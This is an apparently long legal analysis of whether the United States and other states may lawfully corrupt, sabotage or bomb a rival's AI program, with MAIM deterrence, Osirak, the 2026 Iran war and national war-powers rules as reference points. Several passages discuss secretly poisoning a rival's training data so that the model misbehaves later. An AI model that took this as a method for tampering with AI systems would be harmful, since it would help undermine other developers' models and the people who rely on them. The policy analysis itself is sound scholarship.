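| Use of force | Attacks militarily, or does comparable damage by other means | Countermeasures. The US view also allows force. |
| Armed attack | Uses force of the gravest kind | Force in self-defense, if necessary and proportionate |

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice distinguished the two terms in its 1986 ruling on American support for the Contras in Nicaragua. It held that arming and training the rebels was a use of force, but that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. As Just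 Security explains, sending an armed band to do what regular troops would do can be an armed attack, but only supplying weapons is not.

The United States has never accepted this gap. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, quotes a 2012 speech in which Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force. In the same speech, Koh said that a cyber operation causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as force. Case 2, the cyber operation that ruins a data center's power or cooling equipment, would probably meet that test, and the rival could respond with force. Under the Court's stricter test, the rival might be limited to countermeasures. The U.S. position therefore gives more options to both American presidents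 and the countries they target.

For Case 1, the secret corruption of a rival's model, the dispute over sovereignty matters more. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments into three camps:

- France and the African Union, which has 55 members, hold that a state breaks the law whenever it enters another state's networks without permission, even if it does no damage.
- Most Western states follow the approach of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts. They look for physical damage, loss of function or interference with inherently governmental work.
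- Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace, and the United States has said only that a cyber operation may break international law "in certain circumstances".

Under the French view, the operators in Case 1 break the law as soon as they log in. The Tallinn approach gives no clear answer. A model trained on poisoned data has arguably lost some of its function, but nobody can prove it until the model misbehaves, perhaps years later. Under the British view, the operation is lawful unless it amounts to prohibited intervention. Kurosaki doubts that it does, because secret tampering leaves the other government free to choose its policy.

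Kurosaki thinks that the law is moving toward the French position. The Court reasoned in the Nicaragua case that a state that breaks a rule and denies having done so leaves the rule intact, so it is not a decisive objection that China and Russia profess respect for sovereignty while, by most accounts, hacking constantly. Kurosaki also points out that a rule loose enough to let American agencies into foreign laboratories gives the United States no clear legal complaint when someone steals or poisons an American model.

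### Sabotage that may break no rule

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, considered a scenario almost identical to Case 1 in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which draws on their chapter in a 2024 book. They asked whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to train AI. They concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, which rules out a response in self-defense. In most cases it isn't prohibited intervention either, so it gives the United States no grounds for countermeasures.

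But a state needs a legal excuse only if its action would otherwise be unlawful. Corn and Jensen thought data poisoning would probably not amount to force, and they could find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, just as no rule forbids espionage in itself. They pointed to a long history of peacetime sabotage. In the early 1980s, by their account, the United States let the Soviet Union acquire doctored software that eventually caused a major pipeline disaster.

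That leaves the rule against intervention, which prohibits coercing a state on a matter it has the right to decide for itself. In Corn and Jensen's view, the attacker's intended outcome matters more than the corruption of the data. If the United States meant to dictate China's choices or deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation could be coercive. A carefully designed operation might avoid coercion and break no rule, though they were not recommending one.

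This is the most favorable legal point in the literature for a president considering Case 1, but France and the African Union would reject it because they consider the intrusion itself unlawful. It also supports small operations better than decisive ones. An agency that quietly degrades one data set among many can plausibly deny that it is dictating anything, but an agency that sets out to stop a country from ever building AGI is trying to make a major national decision for it.

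### Self-defense before the attack comes

Cases 3 and 4 are plainly uses of force, so the United States would need the Security Council's approval, the consent of the state whose territory it hit, or a claim of self-defense. A rival such as China or Russia could veto the Council's approval. To claim self-defense, the United States would have to argue that an attack was coming, since an AI laboratory has not attacked anyone.

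The traditional standard for anticipatory self-defense comes from the dispute over the steamer *Caroline*. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the ship, which was supplying rebels in Canada from the American side. Secretary of State Daniel Webster told the British that such an act required a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most authorities accept that a state may use force against an imminent armed attack, although Article 51 of the UN Charter mentions only an attack that "occurs".

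States and experts disagree about when an attack is imminent. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term. In the temporal sense, an attack is imminent if it is about to happen. In the contextual sense, it is imminent if this is the last chance to prevent it, even if the attack itself is further off. Most of the Tallinn experts preferred the contextual sense, as does the US government. In 2016 the government listed the factors it weighs: how immediate and how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a pattern of continuing armed activity, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be a less harmful chance to stop it later. It wrote that list with terrorists in mind. According to Anderson, the more conventional view, reflected in the Court's decisions, still requires an attack so close that the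 state has no alternative to force.

Lawyers call force preemptive when it is used against an imminent attack and preventive when it is aimed at a danger that has not yet taken shape, such as a weapon that an unfriendly government might one day build and use. According to Just Security, the US government has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defense. President George W. Bush came close in 2002, when he asserted a right to act against emerging threats before they were fully formed, but his government's legal case to the Security Council for invading Iraq relied on the Council's earlier resolutions.

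The distinction between preemption and prevention matters for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal "preventive sabotage". To a lawyer, "preventive" implies that the threat is not yet imminent, which is the point in dispute. In a later essay, Hendrycks called it preemption.

### The argument for striking, premise by premise

The legal argument for attacking an AI program would go as follows:

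1. AGI would soon give its owner decisive power over other states.
2. The owner would use that power to attack or dominate them.
3. The last chance to prevent this comes before the system exists.
4. The threat is therefore imminent, and the threatened state may act in self-defense.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that no rival could match, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Escaping deterrence would be difficult, however. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can physically isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. He still estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the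 United States alone built superintelligence.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organization, is more skeptical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects progress to come in many steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment confers absolute power. He would be wrong if progress suddenly accelerated once AI systems did most AI research. But this debate is about superintelligence, while the rival in the four cases is close to AGI, an earlier stage. Even under the MAIM theory, the president would be striking a system that might lead to the dangerous one.

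Hendrycks and Khoja think no state could trust a rival not to use the power that superintelligence would give it. They say American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Delaney cites the American record of regime change, but adds that dominating China might do the United States more harm than good, even if it had a decisive lead.

Distrust may be reason enough for a government to assume the worst when planning its defenses, but it is not evidence of an attack. China can already destroy American cities with nuclear weapons, and nobody argues that this alone entitles the United States to bomb Chinese missile fields. The legal argument is weakest here because it relies on the ability to attack as evidence of an intention to attack.

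One variant of the MAIM argument concerns a state that loses control of its own AI system. That danger might be just as grave, but it involves no attacker, so Article 51 would be a weak basis for self-defense unless the state had planned to turn the system on others.

Many of the largest AI data centers are now vulnerable to attack, and a state that waited for a rival's superintelligence might lose its last chance to strike. But Delaney notes that a lagging state might keep up by stealing models, and that nobody has defined the point at which a program becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja also weaken the claim of urgency while defending another part of their theory. When critics objected that AI could improve itself too fast for rivals to respond, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put this process at months to years, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. It would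 also leave time to negotiate, and self-defense requires that a state have no adequate peaceful alternative.

**Imminence.** Even if all of this is true and next week is the last chance to stop the rival from completing AGI, the threat would not be imminent in the legal sense. The Tallinn experts were discussing an adversary already committed to attacking when they asked whether a state that failed to act would be unable to defend itself "when that attack actually starts". Their test helps a state decide when to act against an attack, once it has been established that one is coming.

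Evidence of a planned attack could fill the gap. If American intelligence had intercepted a plan to use the new model to disable US missile submarines as soon as training ended, the president would have a serious claim under the contextual test, because the training run would be preparation for a known attack. Without such evidence, the four premises describe only a reason for fear, which has never been enough to support a claim of self-defense.

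### Is a race for dominance itself aggression?

Defenders of MAIM also treat the race itself as the attack. In a RAND critique, Iskander Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the coercive party is the state pursuing total dominance, that this pursuit "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening sabotage is a proportionate effort to keep some balance of power.

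RAND's description is more accurate as a matter of law. The Charter does not use the phrase "act of war", and aggression means the unlawful use of armed force. No treaty or customary rule makes inventing something an act of aggression, even if the invention would upset the balance of power. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this when they write that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation and that norms will adapt. They may be right, but a new customary rule would need widespread practice by states that believed the law permitted it, and no government has publicly claimed a right to attack another's AI program.

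Article 2(4) also covers threats of force, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. If missile strikes on a rival's data center would breach the Charter, so would a serious public threat to launch them. A threat to poison data would not fall under Article 2(4), but it could still be prohibited intervention because its purpose would be to make another government change its AI policy. The public threats on which MAIM depends are therefore easier to call coercive than sabotage that the victim never notices.

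Mazarr, a coauthor of the RAND critique, proposes that Washington and Beijing formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. RAND objected mainly on practical grounds, arguing that because nobody would know when a program had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and one mistaken report could start a war.

Some lawyers may give up on fitting an existential threat into the Charter. Just Security has described two alternatives that could emerge after the Iran war. One accepts that an attack was illegal but calls it legitimate, as an international commission did with NATO's 1999 bombing over Kosovo. The other claims a right of self-preservation that ordinary rules cannot override. The second would suit MAIM well, but it would let each government judge for itself when its survival was at stake. Because the most advanced AI laboratories are American, China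 could use the same argument to justify a strike on Virginia.

### Osirak and the Iran memorandum

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel made an early version of the last-chance argument, saying that the reactor would produce material for bombs and that an attack after it started running would spread radioactivity over the city.

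The Security Council unanimously rejected Israel's self-defense argument for its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Resolution 487 strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and declared Iraq entitled to redress. The United States voted in favor, and American officials explained that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or planned an attack, and that having the military means to destroy a country is not "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". The resolution was clear on the law, but the Council imposed no penalty. Osirak is still the precedent that weighs most directly against a strike on a foreign AI program.

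The State Department moved away from that position in its April 21, 2026, memorandum on the Iran war, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). Rubinstein, the department's legal adviser, mainly argued that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran when they attacked on February 28. He cited decades of attacks by Iran and its proxies. He expressly did not rely on imminence, reasoning that a state already fighting in self-defense need not show that each new operation answers an imminent attack.

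In a footnote, however, Rubinstein went further, writing that self-defense cannot require a state to wait until a "self-avowedly hostile actor" has a nuclear missile ready to launch, and that "the last effective opportunity" to protect civilians comes before such a regime obtains the weapon. A lawyer could substitute AGI for the nuclear weapon and use this State Department text as the third premise of the argument for striking an AI program.

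Just Security called the memorandum unpersuasive and confused. Its main objection is that Rubinstein mixed up the rules on how to fight with the rules on when a state may use force. The rules on how to fight can apply after the capture of a single soldier, so the existence of an armed conflict does not show that either side was entitled to start or resume the fighting. Russia was already fighting Ukraine through proxies before February 2022, and that did not make its invasion lawful. Just Security also noted that Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June 2025 war, and that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States after it.

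The war has defenders outside the government. The Lawfire post finds three plausible justifications, including an unfinished conflict and imminence in the contextual sense. It emphasizes that Iran held an estimated 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60%, days away from weapons grade, and that its air defenses were unusually weak. Ken Watkin, a former senior Canadian military lawyer, also treats the war as a continuation of an existing one. Several governments have also argued that a series of small attacks can add up to an armed attack. D'Alessandra, however, found no public evidence of an imminent Iranian attack and quoted two Israeli scholars who thought the nuclear danger had become less imminent after the June 2025 strikes.

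The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because Iran's nuclear program had been set back and talks were due to continue the following week. But even if the defenders were right, a president considering an AI strike could not use most of their case, because it depends on decades of Iranian violence against Americans. China has stolen data and threatened its neighbors, but it is not in an unfinished war with the United States, and a neutral country that hosts a data center certainly is not. Only the argument in the footnote could be extended to AI, and Rubinstein limited it to nuclear weapons and openly hostile regimes.

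### How far a data center resembles a reactor

The comparison has some merit because both technologies have civilian and military uses, governments may hide the dangerous part of the work, and a finished system could be much harder to counter than an unfinished one.

Inspectors, however, can measure enriched uranium, and physicists know how much of it a bomb requires and what the bomb will do. No comparable measurement shows that an AI model is about to give a state military dominance. Iran had also promised, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to acquire nuclear weapons, while no state has promised not to build AGI.

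The difficulty of burying large data centers also helps the AI program's owner in this legal argument. Iran buried enrichment sites under mountains, which made it plausible that time to attack was running out. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest AI data centers give off too much heat to go underground easily. An attacker would struggle to claim that it must strike now if the target will still be exposed in six months, unless the AI model would defend it by then.

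Possessing nuclear weapons does not by itself entitle other states to attack, as Just Security notes, and the United States has argued before the International Court of Justice that even threatening to use them may be lawful in some circumstances. By the same reasoning, an AI model still in development is a weak basis for a strike.

### Countermeasures, necessity and reports to the Security Council

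If the self-defense argument fails, U.S. government lawyers might defend sabotage as a countermeasure. The target state must first have broken an obligation owed to the United States, and the response must be proportionate, avoid force and aim to make the target comply. Training a model breaks no such obligation. Stealing American models might, but Kurosaki points out that the United States would struggle to call the theft unlawful while declining to recognize sovereignty as a rule in cyberspace. Secret sabotage is also poorly suited to making a state comply, because the state does not know it is being pressured.

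International law also recognizes a plea of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". Necessity would fit the case of a rival about to lose control of its AI better than self-defense does, because it does not require an attacker. But it cannot excuse aggression, so at most it might cover nonviolent sabotage. Sanctions, export controls and the expulsion of diplomats are generally lawful, so they usually need no excuse.

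A state that claims self-defense must report its actions to the Security Council immediately. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, defended the attack on Iran before the Council on the day it happened and sent a formal letter on March 10. A president cannot publicly deny a covert operation and also report it to the Council as self-defense. In the Nicaragua case, the Court treated a failure to report as possible evidence that the state did not believe its own claim. The president's lawyers will therefore struggle to rely on both secrecy and self-defense.

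### When a data center is a lawful target

Even a state with the right to fight may attack only military objectives. This limit comes from the law of armed conflict, which applies as soon as two states exchange fire, whatever they call the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

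Iran tested the rule on March 2, 2026, when its drones hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to the American company Amazon. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work, and that the strikes disrupted banks and payments. The digital rights group SMEX called it the first deliberate attack on commercial data centers in a war, and cited reports that American and Israeli forces had hit at least two data centers in Tehran.

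Vincent Boulanin, who studies military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the Gulf sites were very likely purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says that a data center materially supporting intelligence analysis or AI-assisted targeting could be a lawful target, but that the public record did not establish this for the sites Iran hit. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that a building serving both soldiers and banks can also be a lawful target. The attacker must then weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain and take precautions to reduce that harm.

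Lawyers usually sort targets by how closely they are tied to the fighting. A data center that selects targets for missiles is part of the fighting, and one that trains a model for the army resembles an arms factory, which lawyers accept as a possible target. A purely commercial data center might at most help pay for the war. The United States claims that such "war-sustaining" objects can be military objectives, and it bombed the Islamic State's oil refineries and tankers on that theory. The theory would expose almost anything that earns money in a modern economy to attack. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* reports that most states, and nearly every group of experts to consider the theory, reject it.

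Even the American theory would rarely make a commercial AI laboratory a lawful target. Jennifer O'Connor, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2016 that the military advantage of attacking an object becomes less certain with each extra link between the object and the fighting. She said oil was a lawful target partly because the Islamic State could not easily replace the income. A great power can replace the revenue of one AI company.

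A more basic difficulty in Cases 3 and 4 is that no war exists until the American missiles land, so the data center is not contributing to military action against the United States. Officials would have to argue that it will contribute to the war that the strike would start. Evidence that the rival's armed forces had ordered the model would help, because "purpose" includes intended future use, but the mere possibility of a general-purpose model one day helping an army would not support the argument.

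The people inside a targeted facility have separate legal protection. In its Venezuela opinion, OLC asserted that civilians who assist in war-sustaining activities may be killed as direct participants in hostilities. Just Security found no support for this among other governments or in the Pentagon's manual, under which even workers in a distant munitions factory are not targets. Before American forces bombed the Islamic State's tankers, they dropped leaflets warning the drivers to leave. AI engineers and technicians deserve at least the same protection, so an attacker may not aim at them and must count their expected deaths when judging whether a strike is proportionate.

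### The four cases

**Case 1** has the best legal position of the four. On Corn and Jensen's analysis, discreetly corrupting the model might not break any rule, in which case the United States would not need to claim self-defense. France and most African governments would call it a violation of sovereignty. The president could weaken the US position by publicly threatening to keep corrupting models until the rival abandoned AGI, because that would look much more like coercion.

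**Case 2** is probably a use of force because machinery breaks. Many lawyers said the same of Stuxnet, though no state has formally claimed that it was a use of force. The rival's training run would not justify the attack, and countermeasures cannot lawfully involve force. Operators could reduce the legal risk by locking the cooling system's software for a few weeks without damaging the equipment. That would still violate sovereignty under the Tallinn approach, since the data center would lose its function, and a long shutdown of an essential site might still count as force.

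**Case 3** is an armed attack on a nuclear power, and on the facts given the United States would have no lawful excuse for it. The rival could strike back in self-defense. Under international law, a state that starts an unlawful attack cannot claim self-defense against a lawful, proportionate response. Under domestic law, by contrast, a president may defend American ships even if the United States fired first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio claimed that the United States had to hit Iran before Iran could retaliate for an Israeli attack. D'Alessandra argues that a state that helps bring about the first strike cannot then preempt the reply.

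**Case 4** is less dangerous but no more lawful. The United States claims a right to act inside states that are unwilling or unable to stop armed groups from attacking it, but that right would not cover a foreign company's servers, which are not an armed group. Unless the host government had consented to the strike, it could defend itself and ask others to help. The rival could then use force to defend the host, with a stronger legal claim than the loss of the data center alone would have given it.

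No court is likely to punish American officials for any of this. The International Criminal Court can't try nationals of nonmember states for aggression, and the United States is not a member. The United States would still owe compensation to the injured state, and other governments would have a duty not to help. Allies may take that duty seriously. Anderson reported that Britain refused to let American forces use its bases for the opening attack on Iran because it believed the operation was probably unlawful. American officials planning a strike that depends on an ally's airfield or airspace therefore have to persuade that ally's lawyers, as well as the president's, that the strike is lawful.

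## How other states authorize such action

An American plan to attack a foreign AI program may depend on other countries' laws. An ally may have to approve the use of its airfields, intelligence or networks. A rival that expects to be attacked may strike first, and its own rules determine who can give that order and how soon. These rules also matter to the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which assumes that each great power could carry out its threat to sabotage a rival's AI program.

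The important questions for each state are who decides, whether the legislature must vote first, how quickly they can decide, what law covers secret sabotage abroad, and who reviews it. Practice often differs from the formal rules on these points.

### Britain's contested convention

A British prime minister can order an attack without a vote in Parliament. The power to deploy the armed forces is part of the royal prerogative, a set of old Crown powers that ministers now exercise without a statute. In an answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament, the Ministry of Defence told MPs that the government is "under no legal obligation" to ask them. It added that publicizing an operation in advance could endanger the lives of those carrying it out.

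Political custom in the UK has sometimes required more than the law. In 2011 the government said it would observe a convention, an unwritten rule that no court enforces, of giving the House of Commons a chance to debate military action except in an emergency. The government later included the principle in the Cabinet Manual, the guide to its own procedures, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*.

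The convention had its greatest success in August 2013, when the Commons voted 285 to 272 against striking Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result, although the law did not require him to. *Does Parliament decide on war?* (Strong, 2023) notes that no prime minister had lost a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782. At the time, Strong thought future governments would feel bound to hold such votes.

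In April 2018 Theresa May ordered a very similar operation in Syria without a vote, citing the need to act while MPs were away for Easter. Three days after the strikes, she told the Commons that the prime minister decides and Parliament judges the decision afterward, and that MPs should have a say beforehand only on large deployments of ground troops (Parallel Parliament, *Military Action Overseas*, 2018). MPs criticized her but refused to censure her. Strong thinks it helped that the operation was over, that nothing had gone wrong, and that many of her critics agreed with the strikes.

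The convention has always had exceptions for emergencies and secret operations. In August 2015 Cameron approved two drone strikes on members of the Islamic State in Syria without asking MPs, explaining that he had needed speed and secrecy. In January 2024 the government went ahead with a planned operation on a Friday when Parliament was not sitting. A parliamentary committee proposed in 2019 that MPs pass a resolution setting out when they expected to be consulted, but no such resolution was passed.

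Strong advises ministers to hold votes anyway, partly because a vote that the opposition supports shows enemies that a change of government will not change the policy. Such a vote would strengthen a public threat of the kind MAIM requires but would not help a surprise attack. A British version of Case 4, the one-night missile strike on a rival's data center in a weaker state, would be much more like 2018 than 2013, and a prime minister who feared losing a vote could cite May's precedent for not holding one.

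Legal advice probably restrains the British government more than Parliament does. The Ministerial Code, which sets standards of conduct for members of the government, requires them to comply with the law, including international law and treaties. A US president who accepts OLC's view of the UN Charter has no equivalent duty. British courts are unlikely to enforce the Code's requirement, however. In 2002 the High Court declined to rule on whether Britain needed another Security Council resolution before invading Iraq.

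### British authorizations for secret operations

British ministers rely on section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* to authorize secret work abroad. The section covers the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ, which intercepts communications and attacks computer systems. MI6 may gather information about people abroad and "perform other tasks" relating to their actions or intentions, and GCHQ may "interfere with" electronic equipment. Both may act only for national security, for the country's economic well-being or against serious crime. Slowing a hostile state's progress toward AGI would easily count as national security.

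Under section 7, a secretary of state can authorize an act outside Britain that would otherwise be a crime or a civil wrong under British law. The minister must be satisfied that the act is necessary for one of the agency's functions, and that arrangements exist to keep its nature and likely consequences reasonable. The authorization can cover a single act, a type of act or a whole operation. It lasts six months, and the minister can renew it. In an urgent case, a senior official may sign the authorization if the minister has expressly agreed, but it then expires after five working days.

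In December 2001, Parliament extended section 7 to cover acts done inside Britain against equipment believed to be abroad. An operator in England who corrupts a foreign laboratory's training data, as in Case 1, could therefore have the same protection as an agent who breaks into the laboratory.

A section 7 authorization directly protects officers from liability in Britain, whereas a presidential finding mainly satisfies a condition that Congress placed on the president. Unlike a finding, it expires, and a cabinet minister can sign it, so the prime minister need not be personally responsible. The act does not require ministers to tell members of Parliament before the operation begins, whereas a president normally must first tell at least a few members of Congress. Neither document protects anyone from prosecution in the country where the sabotage takes place.

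The distinction between intelligence and military personnel also matters less in Britain. The act counts a unit of the armed forces as part of GCHQ while it assists GCHQ at a secretary of state's request, so military specialists can work under the same authorization.

Review comes mostly after authorization. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), led by a senior judge, covered section 7 authorizations in its 2017 annual report and noted that an agency must show that the activity is necessary. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee generally examines operations only once they have ended. In Case 1, a foreign secretary could therefore approve the operation in an afternoon, and the first outsider to question it might do so months later.

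### France

The French Constitution makes the president head of the armed forces and the prime minister responsible for national defense, but in practice the president decides on military action. Parliament must authorize a declaration of war, but France has not declared one since adopting its present constitution in 1958.

Article 35 of the French Constitution, as revised in 2008, covers military interventions abroad without a declaration of war. The government must inform Parliament within three days of the start of an intervention and explain its objectives. Parliament may debate the intervention but does not vote. If the operation lasts more than four months, the government needs Parliament's authorization to extend it, and can ask the National Assembly to make the final decision if the Senate disagrees.

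President François Hollande used this freedom in 2013. He announced on January 11 that French forces were already fighting jihadist groups in Mali, whose government had asked for help, and Parliament approved the extension in April. France also joined the April 2018 strikes on Syria, which ended long before Parliament could have voted. The French limit is about twice as long as the 60 days in the War Powers Resolution, and neither limit constrains a strike that ends in one night.

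French law barely addresses secret sabotage. The defense code assigns the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, to carry out whatever action the government entrusts to it within the service's remit, wording that resembles the loose 1947 clause from which the CIA's covert action grew. For soldiers, the code removes criminal liability for the use of force in operations abroad, and since 2018 it has expressly covered digital operations. But it protects only soldiers who respect international law. A French officer ordered to corrupt a foreign model in Case 1 might therefore not be protected, because France holds that entering another state's networks without permission is itself a violation of sovereignty.

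The French parliament has a delegation that oversees the intelligence services, but it cannot examine operations in progress. French judges also usually decline to review decisions to deploy forces, as the country's highest administrative court did over Kosovo in 2000. New Zealand police uncovered the best-known act of French sabotage. In July 1985, DGSE agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbor and killed a photographer. New Zealand caught and convicted two of the agents, and the French defense minister resigned.

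### Germany

German law is the most restrictive of the European systems. Article 87a of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, allows the armed forces to be used only for defense unless the constitution expressly permits another use, and Article 26 prohibits preparing a war of aggression. In 1994 the Constitutional Court held that armed deployments abroad need the consent of the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of parliament.

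The Parliamentary Participation Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, 2005) sets out the procedure for applying that ruling. The government must send the Bundestag a request in good time before the deployment starts. The request must describe the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, the expected duration and the cost. Members can accept or reject it but cannot amend it, and they can withdraw their consent later. Planning and preparation need no consent, so the German military could prepare an attack on a data center without asking the Bundestag.

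The act allows a shorter procedure only for missions that are small, of little significance and not part of a war, which would exclude a missile strike on a great power's most valuable data center. The act's examples are a scouting party armed for self-defense and individual soldiers serving with allied or UN forces. Under this procedure, the Bundestag is taken to have agreed unless a parliamentary group or 5% of all members demand a debate within seven days.

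The exception most relevant to AI is for imminent danger. If a deployment cannot wait, the German government may start it without the Bundestag's prior consent. It must inform the Bundestag in a suitable way before and during the mission, request consent without delay, and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. On paper, the exception would fit a case in which the chancellor learned that a rival was days from AGI.

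The courts and the Bundestag's lawyers read the exception narrowly. In *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz und exekutive Eilkompetenz im Kontext rechtlich umstrittener Auslandseinsätze der Bundeswehr* (2018), the Bundestag's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, considered whether the government could use the exception to join allied strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites. The standard example of an urgent mission is the rescue of German citizens. The lawyers saw no such urgency over Syria, because the United States had already asked for help, the April strikes were a model for the operation, Germans had been debating it for days, and the Bundestag had shown that it could vote quickly.

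Germany's Constitutional Court held in a 2015 judgment on the evacuation of people from Libya that judges can fully review whether danger was imminent, without deferring to the government. The government has discretion only over whether the mission makes political and military sense. This is nearly the reverse of American practice, in which courts avoid the question and the Office of Legal Counsel asks only whether the president's conclusion was reasonable.

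The research service added that neither consent nor urgency can make an operation lawful if it violates international law or the constitution. The Bundestag may not approve such a mission in advance or afterward. This limit would matter more than the need for a vote in most of the attacks on AI programs that MAIM envisages.

#### The new sabotage powers

German spies had far less freedom than British ones until this year. On November 13, 2026, the Bundestag passed a broad reform of intelligence law (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*) by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Martin, 2026, *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers*). Once the new powers take effect, the agencies may hack foreign systems, sabotage adversaries' supply chains and take down servers run by state-backed hackers. When the cabinet approved the bill in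 August, the German broadcaster DW expected the powers to take effect in early 2027.

Some of the methods closely resemble Case 1. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Nina Warken, the minister who oversees the foreign intelligence service (BND), said its officers could replace components in a delivery with faulty ones, or enter the computer systems of drone factories and chemical weapons laboratories to sabotage them. Secretly replacing good training data with bad data would apply the same idea.

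The August bill limits when the BND may act much more tightly than how it may act, though accounts of the conditions differ somewhat. n-tv's *BND soll künftig auch im Ausland zuschlagen dürfen* (2026) reported that the BND could commit sabotage in a state of defense and disable computer systems abroad in response to cyberattacks. DW added a "state of tension", a constitutional category for a serious crisis before a war. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* refers more loosely to defined threat conditions. It adds that the BND would need approval from the Independent Control Council, an oversight body, before sabotaging a weapons facility or disabling hackers' servers.

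If the trigger is a constitutional state of tension or defense, the Bundestag must normally declare it by a two-thirds majority, so parliament would have to vote publicly before secret sabotage could begin. A foreign laboratory's progress toward AGI would not lead to such a vote, except perhaps alongside a military crisis.

### Israel

Under Section 40 of Basic Law: The Government, one of a series of Israeli laws with constitutional status, the state may start a war only if the cabinet decides to do so. Military action needed to defend the state and public security does not require a cabinet decision. Neither requires a prior vote by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, but the government must notify the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee as soon as possible.

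In April 2018 the Knesset amended section 40 to extend the rule to significant military action that is nearly certain to lead to war. The amendment also allowed the full cabinet to delegate the decision to a smaller committee of ministers, and let the prime minister and defense minister decide alone in extreme circumstances. That last power was so controversial that the Knesset repealed it within months. The decision therefore belongs to the cabinet or, in practice, to the security cabinet, a committee of senior ministers.

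The "nearly certain" threshold resembles the escalation part of OLC's test but is much higher. The government could therefore treat a strike that carried a 30% chance of war as ordinary military action. Courts have given the government leeway in that classification. During the 2006 fighting in Lebanon, which lasted more than a month, the Supreme Court refused to treat it as a war that needed a formal decision under section 40. The security cabinet did formally declare war after the Hamas attack in October 2023.

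Israeli cabinets have approved attacks collectively while preserving surprise. Ministers approved the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in October 1980, more than seven months before the strike, and left the timing to a few people. In September 2007 the security cabinet approved the destruction of a reactor in Syria, again leaving the final order to a small group, and the bombers struck within hours. Israel did not officially admit responsibility for the Syrian strike until 2018. In June 2025 the security cabinet approved the attack on Iran on the night it began.

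The opening of the 2026 war left even less time for deliberation. Anderson reported that the United States and Israel adjusted their plans to hit a meeting of senior Iranian leaders. A cabinet can approve a campaign in advance, but it can hardly reconvene whenever intelligence reveals a better target.

Secret sabotage has even less formal law behind it. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency, answers to the prime minister and has no statute of its own, unlike the domestic security service, whose powers the Knesset set out in 2002. The Mossad's authority is usually traced to the government's general power to do anything the law has not assigned to another authority. A Knesset subcommittee receives secret briefings. The rules for approving operations are not public, so outsiders know of those rules mainly from journalists and retired officials.

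### Cases 1 and 4 in Berlin and Jerusalem

Suppose the German and Israeli governments receive the same warning that a hostile state's program will reach AGI within a week.

For Case 1, the Israeli prime minister could approve the operation with the head of the Mossad and a few ministers. The main legal question would be whether the operation served the state's security. Nobody would have to notify the full Knesset. Stuxnet suggests that Israeli officials would regard corrupting data as mild. The real constraint would be access, as it would be for the CIA.

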